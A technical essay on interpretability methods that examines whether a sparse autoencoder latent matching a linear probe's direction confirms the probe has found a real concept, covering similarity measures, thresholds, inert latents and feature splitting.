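# Feature splitting, feature absorption and dictionary size: can a learned dictionary confirm that a probe has found a concept?

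## Probes, sparse dictionaries and the argument that compares them

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out what it computes. Much of their work is looking for concepts, which are properties that people can name and label, such as "this word starts with S" or "this request has harmful intent". A researcher who already has a concept in mind can collect labelled examples and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise it from the network's internal state. A researcher who does not know what to look for can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled internal states and rebuilds each state from a few of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends supervised methods such as probes for crisp concepts that people can define in advance, and SAEs for exploration.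 It also describes probes as a standard tool for finding safety-relevant concepts, such as refusal and implanted backdoors.

Researchers sometimes check a probe by looking for a dictionary entry that points in the same direction. They take a match as a sign that the probe has found something the network really represents. The problem is that the entries change with the dictionary's size, its sparsity setting and even its random initialization. A large dictionary may divide one concept among several entries (feature splitting), or an entry may fail to respond to some examples of its own concept (feature absorption).

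### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list at each layer is the token's activation vector, $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is typically in the thousands. Researchers often take this vector from the residual stream, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it.

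The idea that a concept is a direction in this space owes much to early work on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so one gender direction seems to lead from one word of each pair to the other. The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some features are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, but each piece of it covers one feature in one model.

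A probe's accuracy also depends on how a person frames the concept. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. This is a reason to distinguish a concept, which is a property that people can name and label, from a feature, which is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not anybody has a name for it. In this case "white piece" is a concept, but the network's feature was apparently "my piece".

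If features are directions, an activation is a weighted sum of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i,$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in the text and $a_i$ is its representation vector, the direction along which the network stores it. Most of the $z_i$ are zero on any one input, since a given piece of text is about only a few things.

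A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks get around this limit by representing features as nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. The maximum number of directions whose pairwise inner products all stay below a small $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially with $d$.

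Feature directions that are not orthogonal interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example with five feature directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto direction 1 returns $1 + \cos 72° \approx 1.31$ instead of 1. The extra 0.31 comes from feature 2. A network can still work with errors of this size as long as few features are active at once.

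The best direction for reading a feature with a linear projection need not be the direction in which it is stored. Garg and colleagues call the reading direction $b_i$ the probe vector. It returns $\sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$, where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its storage direction, so it works when $\langle b_i, a_i \rangle$ is near 1 and $\langle b_i, a_j \rangle$ is near 0 for every other feature $j$. The storage directions do not have to be perpendicular to one another. However, linear readout needs more dimensions than non-linear decoding. With $k$ features active out of $m$, a non-linear decoder can work with a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$, whereas Garg and colleagues prove that linear readout needs close to $k^2$ times a logarithm.

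### Probes

A linear probe scores an activation with a weighted sum of its coordinates. The most common recipe is logistic regression, which models the probability that the concept is present as

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The weight vector $w$ is the probe direction. A simpler recipe needs no optimisation at all: average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract, which gives $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, the difference of means.

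Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions even when both work correctly. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a case in which the network stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Suppose truth lies along $(1, 0)$, and the other feature lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and varies widely in the data, independently of truth. The other feature averages out of both means, so the difference of means points along $(1, 0)$. Logistic regression on cleanly separable data moves towards the separator with the widest margin, whose direction is $(0.8, -0.6)$, perpendicular to the other feature. The cosine of the angle between the two directions found is 0.8. In the terms of Garg and colleagues, the difference of means has found the representation vector and logistic regression has found a probe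 vector. In their experiments on true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as other kinds, and that their directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most $k$ non-zero weights. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it to find which individual neurons carry a concept, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues apply it to the entries of an SAE in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Trying every set of $k$ units is practical only for small problems, so researchers usually rank the units first. They can rank them by the difference between a unit's average activation on positive and on negative examples, or train a full probe with a penalty on large weights and keep the $k$ units with the largest weights. Then they fit an ordinary probe on those $k$ units alone. With $k = 1$, this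 tests whether a single unit is enough to detect the concept.

Precision and recall show how such a probe fails. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, recall is the share of true examples it identifies, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. Gurnee and colleagues point out that high precision with low recall can mean the chosen units represent something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns when the label was French text.

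People worry that a probe's good score does not prove much about the network. A probe trained to detect "politician" on a list of people's names, some of them politicians, may instead learn a broader feature for political content, because nothing in the data separates the two. Truth is a harder case. For plain sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log-probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it, so a probe trained on those sentences alone might detect likely text instead of truth. For negated sentences ("is not in"), the correlation was −0.63, so a probe that detected likely text would tend to get them wrong.

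*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) documents a cruder failure in probes fitted by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large weights. These probes put most of their weight on directions in which the activations barely vary. The link between those directions and the target did not replicate on a separate sample of prompts, and swapping activations along them did not change the network's output as it should have.

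### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE attacks the equation $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$ with neither the directions nor the strengths given. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In these equations $\sigma$ stands for an activation function that produces no negative values and sets most entries to zero, not for the logistic curve above. Each coordinate of $f(x)$ belongs to one latent. The latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its bias determine when it fires and how strongly, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use the word "latent" to distinguish these learned units from the features that the network is thought to have. The distinction is useful because researchers dispute whether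 latents and features coincide.

Training minimises a loss with two parts, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write (leaving aside an extra term that some designs need) as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and $S$ penalises codes that use many latents. Neither term uses concept labels. A larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse.

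One choice in training an SAE is its width, the number of latents, which is usually many times $d$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The nominal width can overstate the number of working latents, because some become "dead": they stop firing during training and never recover. About 7% of the latents in that dictionary were dead, and Gao and colleagues mention another group's dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million were alive.

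The other main choice is sparsity, usually measured by L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input. Early SAEs controlled L0 indirectly through an L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i |f_i|$, on the total size of the activations. Shrinking an activation lowers this penalty even when the latent should fire at full strength, so L1 biases every active latent towards zero. The TopK design of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. JumpReLU, the design in *Gemma Scope 2*, gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it.

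The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed use the same kind of data and minimise the same loss, but start from different weights. Even if they learned identical directions, they would list them in a different order, so *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) pairs each latent in one dictionary with its most similar latent in the other before comparing them.

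Someone who downloads a ready-made dictionary still faces these choices. For four layers of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues offer residual-stream SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to about a million and L0 settings of 10, 50 and 150, plus extra seeds for one combination. A researcher with a probe at one of those layers can compare it with about a dozen dictionaries.

### The matching argument

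The direct way to test whether a network uses a direction is to replace the activation's component along that direction with its value from another input and see whether the behaviour changes. Comparing the probe with a dictionary is much less work, because somebody else has often trained the dictionary already and the comparison needs only one similarity score per latent, usually the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the latent's. What should count as similar is an open question, which *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) examines for pairs of latents. Published comparisons of probes with dictionaries include *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), on sentiment, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), on whether a question is answerable.

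The main attraction of comparing a probe with a dictionary is that the dictionary is trained without the probe's labels. If a badly chosen list of names has skewed a probe for "politician", that list had no influence on the dictionary. Agreement between the two therefore looks like independent evidence that the probe has found the concept.

Researchers also run the comparison in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues used 61 labelled datasets to test whether their dictionaries contained latents for known concepts, and Chanin and colleagues used probes to pick out the latents that they wanted to study. In that work the probe is the yardstick and the latent is on trial. The matching argument swaps the roles, and it needs four premises:

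1. A high similarity between a probe direction and a latent means that both stand for the same concept.
2. If the network has a feature for the concept, the dictionary gives it one latent.
3. That latent would also appear at another width, sparsity or seed.
4. A match would be unlikely if the concept were not a feature of the network.

Premise 1 is natural for anyone who accepts that concepts are directions. Premise 2 expresses an early hope for SAEs, which Leask and colleagues trace to a conjecture that a large enough dictionary might recover the network's "true features". Premise 3 has a precedent in classical dictionary learning. Levine explains that when the codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries. Real activations do not meet those conditions, because features co-occur.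 Premise 4 draws on the fact that two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

People use the argument both to confirm probes and to reject them. Suppose a probe for harmful intent closely matches a latent. By premise 1, the latent also stands for harmful intent, and by premise 4, such a match would be unlikely if the network had no feature for it. The researcher therefore concludes that the probe has found a real feature. If no latent comes close to the probe, the researcher reasons that a feature for harmful intent would have a latent, by premise 2, and that the choice of dictionary should not matter, by premise 3. The researcher then concludes that the probe learned a spurious correlate, perhaps an angry tone or the mention of weapons. Rejecting a probe this way also relies on the converse of premise 1, that a probe and a latent for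 the same concept will be similar.

The same reasoning fits into two probabilities. Write $F$ for "the concept is a feature of the network" and $M$ for "the probe matches a latent". Premises 1 to 3, with that converse, amount to saying that $P(M \mid F)$ is high, and premise 4 says that $P(M \mid \text{not } F)$ is low. A match multiplies the odds in favour of $F$ by

$$\frac{P(M \mid F)}{P(M \mid \text{not } F)},$$

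and a mismatch multiplies them by

$$\frac{1 - P(M \mid F)}{1 - P(M \mid \text{not } F)}.$$

If $P(M \mid F)$ is 0.9 and $P(M \mid \neg F)$ is 0.05, both invented values, a match multiplies the odds of $F$ by 18 and a mismatch divides them by about 9.5. If $P(M \mid F)$ were only 0.5, a match would still multiply the odds by 10, but a mismatch would only roughly halve them.

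## What it means for a probe direction to match a latent

The first premise of the matching argument is that a probe direction and a latent stand for the same concept if they are similar enough. Researchers usually measure similarity with the cosine between the probe direction and the latent's decoder column. But a latent also has an encoder, which determines when it fires, and its contribution affects what the network does next. A probe and a latent can agree in one of these respects and differ in the others.

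### Three measures of similarity

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, by Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, defines a separate measure for each respect. Write $f_j(x)$ for the strength with which latent $j$ fires on activation $x$, and $d_j$ for its decoder column, scaled to length 1. Decoder similarity is the cosine between two decoder columns:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle.$$

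Co-activation compares when and how strongly the two latents fire:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over some body of text. Activations are never negative, so $\rho$ runs from 0, for latents that never fire together, to 1, for latents that always fire in the same proportion.

Causal similarity compares what happens to the network's output when a researcher removes each latent's contribution. If $G$ is the map from the activation to the output, removing latent $j$ changes the output by $e_j(x) = G(x - f_j(x)\,d_j) - G(x)$, and the measure is

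$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle e_j, e_k \rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j \rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k \rVert^2}}.$$

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small examples to prove that decoder similarity and co-activation can vary independently, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. In the first, every activation lies along a single direction $g$, so $x = zg$ with $z \geq 0$. Two latents both have $g$ as their decoder column, but one fires with strength $z$ when $z \leq 2$ and the other fires with strength $z$ when $z > 2$. Together they reconstruct $x$ exactly. Their decoder cosine is 1, but their co-activation is 0 because they never fire together. In the second example, every activation is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. Two latents both fire with strength $z$, and their decoder columns are $g_1$ and $g_2$. The reconstruction is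 again exact, but the decoder cosine is 0 and the co-activation is 1.

These examples prove that such pairs are possible, but not that training often produces them. The second example would be wasteful in a sparse dictionary, since one latent along $g_1 + g_2$ could replace both latents. When Leask and colleagues compared two small SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents, they found that decoder and activation similarity agreed closely for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5 ($R^2 = 0.87$). So a high cosine between latents is usually a fair guide to co-activation, at least in small dictionaries.

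Decoder cosine is a weaker guide to causal effects. If the rest of the network were linear, with matrix $J$, causal similarity would equal the co-activation times the cosine between $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$. Two latents that never fire together would then have a causal similarity of zero, even if their decoder columns $d_j$ and $d_k$ were identical. The later layers can also change the angle between two directions. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and two latents write along $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$. Their decoder cosine is 0.98, but if the later layers respond only to $v$, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

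All three comparisons also apply to a probe. The probe direction replaces $d_j$, the probe's score or the labels replace the latent's activation, and a researcher can intervene along either direction to compare effects. Researchers usually make only the first comparison, between directions.

### Partial matches

Correspondence between latents is often asymmetric, which a cosine cannot capture. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, which finds the way to move mass from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent's energy is the average of $f_j^2$, and its mass is its share of the total energy in its dictionary. Moving mass from latent $j$ in one dictionary to latent $k$ in another carries a penalty of $2(1 - \rho(j,k))$ per unit, which is 0 if the two always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. A transport plan must move all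 the mass out of each latent in the first dictionary and give each latent in the second exactly its own mass. The method picks the plan that minimizes the total penalty, with an extra term that spreads the mass out a little.

If the plan moves an amount $P_{jk}$ from latent $j$, whose mass is $a_j$, to latent $k$, whose mass is $b_k$, then $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of $j$ that goes to $k$, and $P_{jk}/b_k$ is the share of $k$ that comes from $j$. These shares can be very different, so how well two latents match can depend on which one you start from. In two 64-latent dictionaries for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, one latent from each had "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top tokens. On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. The second latent evidently also fires on text that the first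 does not cover, or fires more strongly than the first.

The shares also depend on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether they were the same for stories about animals and stories about families, and rejected equality in 91 of 120 tests. Even a large share does not establish that two latents mean the same thing or have the same effect on the output.

The disagreement between dictionaries is concentrated in latents with little energy, which fire rarely or weakly. Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries trained from different seeds for three models, at widths of 3,072 and 6,144. They grouped the latents by energy and measured each group's share of the transport cost. The strongest latents held half of the energy but accounted for 16–29% of the cost, while the weakest held only a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28–40%. This matters for safety probes because a concept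 like harmful intent is rare in ordinary text, so any latent for it is likely to have low energy.

### Reading directions and writing directions

A latent reads the activation with its encoder row and writes to the reconstruction along its decoder column. Some probes find reading directions and others find writing directions, so a researcher who compares a probe direction with the wrong one of the latent's two directions can miss a real match.

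The distinction comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a classifier's weights do not show where in the brain a signal comes from. Suppose one sensor records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and a second records only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers $s$, so the weights are $(1, -1)$. The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second sensor records none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the direction along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. Here the pattern is $(1, 0)$, and its cosine with the filter is 0.71.

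A filter has to respond to its signal and cancel everything else, and the second task pulls it away from the pattern. This is why logistic regression and the difference of means disagreed in the earlier example, where the network stores truth along $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and an unrelated feature along $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the activation is $x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2$, the logistic-regression direction $w = (0.8, -0.6)$ returns

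$$w \cdot x = 0.8\,z_1 + (0.48 - 0.48)\,z_2 = 0.8\,z_1,$$

which depends only on the first feature, even though the cosine between $w$ and $a_1$ is just 0.8. A dictionary that had learned this feature perfectly would have $(1, 0)$ as the decoder column and a multiple of $(0.8, -0.6)$ as the encoder row.

The gap can be much wider when there are more features. A readout that is unaffected by the other features must be perpendicular to all of them. The best such readout is the part of $a_1$ that is perpendicular to the rest, and its cosine with $a_1$ is the length of that part. Suppose a hundred other features, all perpendicular to one another, each have a cosine of 0.09 with $a_1$. Each is almost perpendicular to $a_1$, but together they account for $100 \times 0.09^2 = 0.81$ of its squared length, so the cosine between the readout and $a_1$ drops to $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44$.

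Gaps this large occur in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares weights and patterns for 150 probes, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers in two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. If a dictionary had a latent whose decoder column was exactly the pattern, a researcher who compared it with the probe's weights would typically get a cosine of 0.2 or 0.3 and report no match. Comparing the wrong pair of directions lowers $P(M \mid F)$, the chance that a real feature produces a match, and so makes a mismatch weaker evidence against the probe.

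Haufe and colleagues give a formula for turning a filter into a pattern. For a single probe with weights $w$, it is

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example with two features, if they vary independently with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, then $\Sigma_x = v_1 a_1 a_1^\top + v_2 a_2 a_2^\top$. Multiplying by $w$ removes the second term, because $w$ is perpendicular to $a_2$, and leaves $0.8\,v_1 a_1$. This points along $(1, 0)$, as it should.

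A researcher who wants the pattern can usually subtract one class mean from the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that for a linear discriminant, a standard type of linear classifier, the formula returns exactly this difference. The result was nearly the same for the 150 probes, with a median cosine of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference of means.

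A difference-of-means direction should therefore be compared with the decoder columns, and the weights of a logistic-regression probe with the encoder rows. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise treats a difference of means as a pattern and a linear probe as a filter.

Neither comparison is exact. An encoder row learns to cancel interference across all of the SAE's training text, whereas a probe learns to cancel only what varies in its labelled examples. A difference of means also includes any other feature that tends to accompany the concept. Suppose that in the two-feature example, positive examples exceed negative ones on average by 1 on the first feature and by 0.5 on the second. The difference of means is then $(1.3, 0.4)$, whose cosine with $(1, 0)$ is 0.96. The readout $(0.8, -0.6)$ is unaffected by the second feature, however often it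 appears.

In three language models, Sadeghi and Becker also tested a series of directions running from a discriminant, which corrects for variation within each class, to the plain difference of means. Directions near the discriminant end detected truthfulness and sentiment best, scoring a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output, worked best closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, at the same level of side effects on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. Because a direction can detect a concept very well and still steer poorly, a probe's accuracy does not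 show that it has found the direction the network writes.

### Latents that match but never fire

Even the right decoder comparison doesn't measure whether the latent fires when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked this in a toy network, where the true feature directions are known. The network compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 of them and dropping the other 10. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, each with 128 latents. The good one keeps 4 active latents per input, and the deliberately degraded one keeps 13. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder column had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented each feature on its own 500 times and called the matched latent inert if it never fired.

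The most useful counts come from Bal's rerun of the audit with a deterministic training procedure. The good dictionary recovered all 22 features, and 2 of the matched latents were inert. The degraded dictionary recovered 18 features, and 3 of the matched latents were inert. The inert latents were close matches. The two in the good dictionary had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, and one of the three in the degraded dictionary reached 0.9995.

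All five cases have the same cause. The toy network saves space by storing some pairs of features along opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a latent along this axis fires for one feature and never for the other. In the good dictionary, the latent that matched both fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. It counted as a match for feature 8 only because Bal's measure ignores the sign.

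Keeping the sign of the cosine would rule out all five of these matches, so the audit is mostly evidence against using unsigned cosines. Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for each opposite pair. However, the procedure keeps only the latent with the highest unsigned cosine for each feature, so it could have missed a slightly less aligned latent that does fire for feature 8.

The inert latents still worked for steering. When Bal forced the shared latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the outputs for other features moved on average. A latent can therefore be useless for detecting a feature even though its decoder direction is very effective for changing it. Besides opposite directions, feature absorption can also keep a latent inactive, and does so in real language models. In TopK dictionaries, a latent can also be inactive because only a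 limited number of latents can be active at once and others have larger activations.

The counts of 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 are a better guide than the abstract of Bal's paper, which says that up to 77% of features passing the recovery bar were inert. The 77% comes from an earlier run of the degraded dictionary, in which 17 of 22 matched latents never fired. But those 22 include every feature's nearest latent, however poor the match. Bal names only one of the 17 as passing the 0.90 bar, with a cosine of 0.92. In the earlier experiments, dictionaries with this setting recovered only 11% of the features on average, so few of the 22 pairs could have passed. The counts of 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 also come from one toy network and one training run per dictionary.

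Bal found that a higher cosine tended to go with a more specific causal effect. Among matched latents that fired, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.86 in the good dictionary and 0.47 in the degraded one. Cosine is thus more informative in a good dictionary than in a poor one, where researchers need a reliable check more.

Bal also applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, such as astronomy or beekeeping, Bal wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and took the difference of means as the concept's direction. Bal lowered the matching threshold to 0.5, but only 7 concepts had a latent above it, and 1 of those 7 latents was inert. With so few latents, the 95% confidence interval for the inert share runs from below 1% to about 58%. The evidence that a latent never fires is also weaker here than in the toy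 network, because it rests on eight prompts.

The same experiment revealed a different problem for premise 1. One latent was the nearest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value, and some were negative. The latent probably doesn't represent all eight concepts. It may respond to something the prompts share, or it may have several meanings, and the cosines alone are not enough to tell which.

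### Where the 0.7 threshold comes from

Many comparisons count a cosine of 0.7 or higher as a match. Leask and colleagues chose this threshold after adding single latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. Latents whose best cosine with the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while latents above 0.7 tended to worsen it because they duplicated something already there. They say the choice came from exploratory analysis, and they used 0.4 for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2, so a pair with a cosine of 0.5 would count as a match in Gemma 2 but not in GPT-2.

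Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a threshold of 0.7 to compare dictionaries trained from different seeds. Their rule is stricter because a latent's encoder and decoder cosines must both reach 0.7 with the same counterpart. They observed that the cosines fell into two groups, one high and one low, and when most pairs are far from the threshold, moving it slightly changes few matches. But both papers chose the threshold for comparing latents with other latents. Cosines between probes and latents need not fall into two groups, and if many of them lie between 0.5 and 0.8, the choice of threshold largely determines how many probes pass.

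A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. It corresponds to an angle of about 46°, with slightly more than half of the probe direction's squared length perpendicular to the latent's direction. Two perpendicular probes can both match the same latent. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $(0.71, 0.71)$. If premise 1 were true at this threshold, all three directions would have to stand for the same concept.

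One remedy is to require that activations agree as well. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) matched latents between two dictionaries for the language model Qwen3-8B only if their decoder cosine was above 0.7 and their activations had a correlation of at least 0.7 across tokens. Of the 64,450 working latents in the standard dictionary, 8,661 (13%) had a match. The other dictionary used a different kind of encoder, so the low figure reflects real differences between the dictionaries as well as the stricter test.

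Another remedy is to choose the threshold by testing whether matches serve their intended purpose. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) fits separate thresholds for the encoder and decoder cosines to predict which pairs of latents pass such a test.

The cosine threshold for a match should also depend on how reproducible the probe is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained five versions of each of its 150 probes on overlapping parts of the same data. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other for the weights, but 0.99 for the difference of means. Requiring a cosine of 0.9 with a latent is therefore reasonable for a difference of means, but makes little sense for a weight vector that does not agree that well with its own retrained versions.

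## Feature splitting: one concept spread over several latents as the dictionary grows

The matching argument's second premise is that if the network has a feature for a concept, the dictionary has one latent for it. Whether it does depends on the dictionary's width. Leask and colleagues describe an early example from Bricken and colleagues, who in 2023 found a latent for base64, a format that encodes binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents covered base64. One fired on letters in base64 text, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. This is an example of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a large dictionary divide up a concept that one latent covers in a smaller one.

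### Counting the parts

Chanin and colleagues measure splitting inside a single dictionary, without comparing it to a smaller one. They train k-sparse probes on the dictionary's latents to recognise tokens that start with a given letter, and increase $k$, the number of latents a probe can use, from 1 to 15. If one extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that latent as another part of a split.

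Their example comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an upper-case "L". A probe that uses both recognises "starts with L" much better than a probe that uses only one. For the letter "N", extra latents make little difference. Chanin and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at cases like "L", where F1 jumped by 0.05 to 0.1. They don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and someone may want to treat the two cases separately.

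However, the measure can miss most of the latents when a concept splits into many small parts. Suppose forty latents each fire on a different fortieth of a concept's examples, and on nothing else. A probe that uses $k$ of them has perfect precision and a recall of $k/40$, so its F1 is $2k/(40+k)$. Each latent adds less to F1 than the one before it. The thirteenth adds less than 0.03, so the count stops at twelve, when F1 is 0.46.

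### Split latents, composed latents and new ones

A larger dictionary can also have latents for things that the smaller one missed altogether, which is not splitting. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell the two cases apart. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time from 768 latents to 98,304. Since a reconstruction is a sum of contributions $f_j(x)\,d_j$, they could move a latent from one dictionary to another by adding its term to the sum. They call a latent from the larger dictionary "novel" if adding it improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction and a "reconstruction latent" if adding it makes the reconstruction worse. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents with the cosine threshold of 0.7.

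Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel, meaning that they had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with its nearest counterparts is only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere, a bigger gap than in the larger dictionary (2.52 and 2.23). Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so novel latents can supply roughly half of the improvement. Leask and colleagues also found both novel latents and latents with close counterparts in a pair of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

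Leask and colleagues then linked each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary that it resembled, and swapped whole groups at a time. The swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger dictionary represents similar information with fewer active latents. In some groups, one latent from the smaller dictionary corresponds to two narrower ones in the larger dictionary, which is ordinary feature splitting. In others, a single latent from the larger dictionary resembles several from the smaller one, which they call composition.

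Composition can happen because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with six perpendicular directions, three for colours (red, green, blue) and three for shapes (circle, square, triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each direction, so two fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one fires. Both reconstruct every object exactly, but the nine-latent dictionary has an L0 of 1 instead of 2. Its L1 penalty is also lower, because two latents firing at strength 1 incur a penalty of 2, whereas one latent along their sum incurs $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The larger dictionary has latents for "blue square" and "red circle" even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

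Splitting and composition can be the same event. Here the "blue" latent has split into three narrower ones, each combining blue with a shape. If all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common, a difference-of-means probe for "blue" points along the blue direction minus half the red and half the green. Its cosine is 0.82 with the "blue" latent in the small dictionary, but 0.58 with each of the three blue-shape latents in the larger one. At a threshold of 0.7, the same probe on the same network passes with the six-latent dictionary and fails with the nine-latent one.

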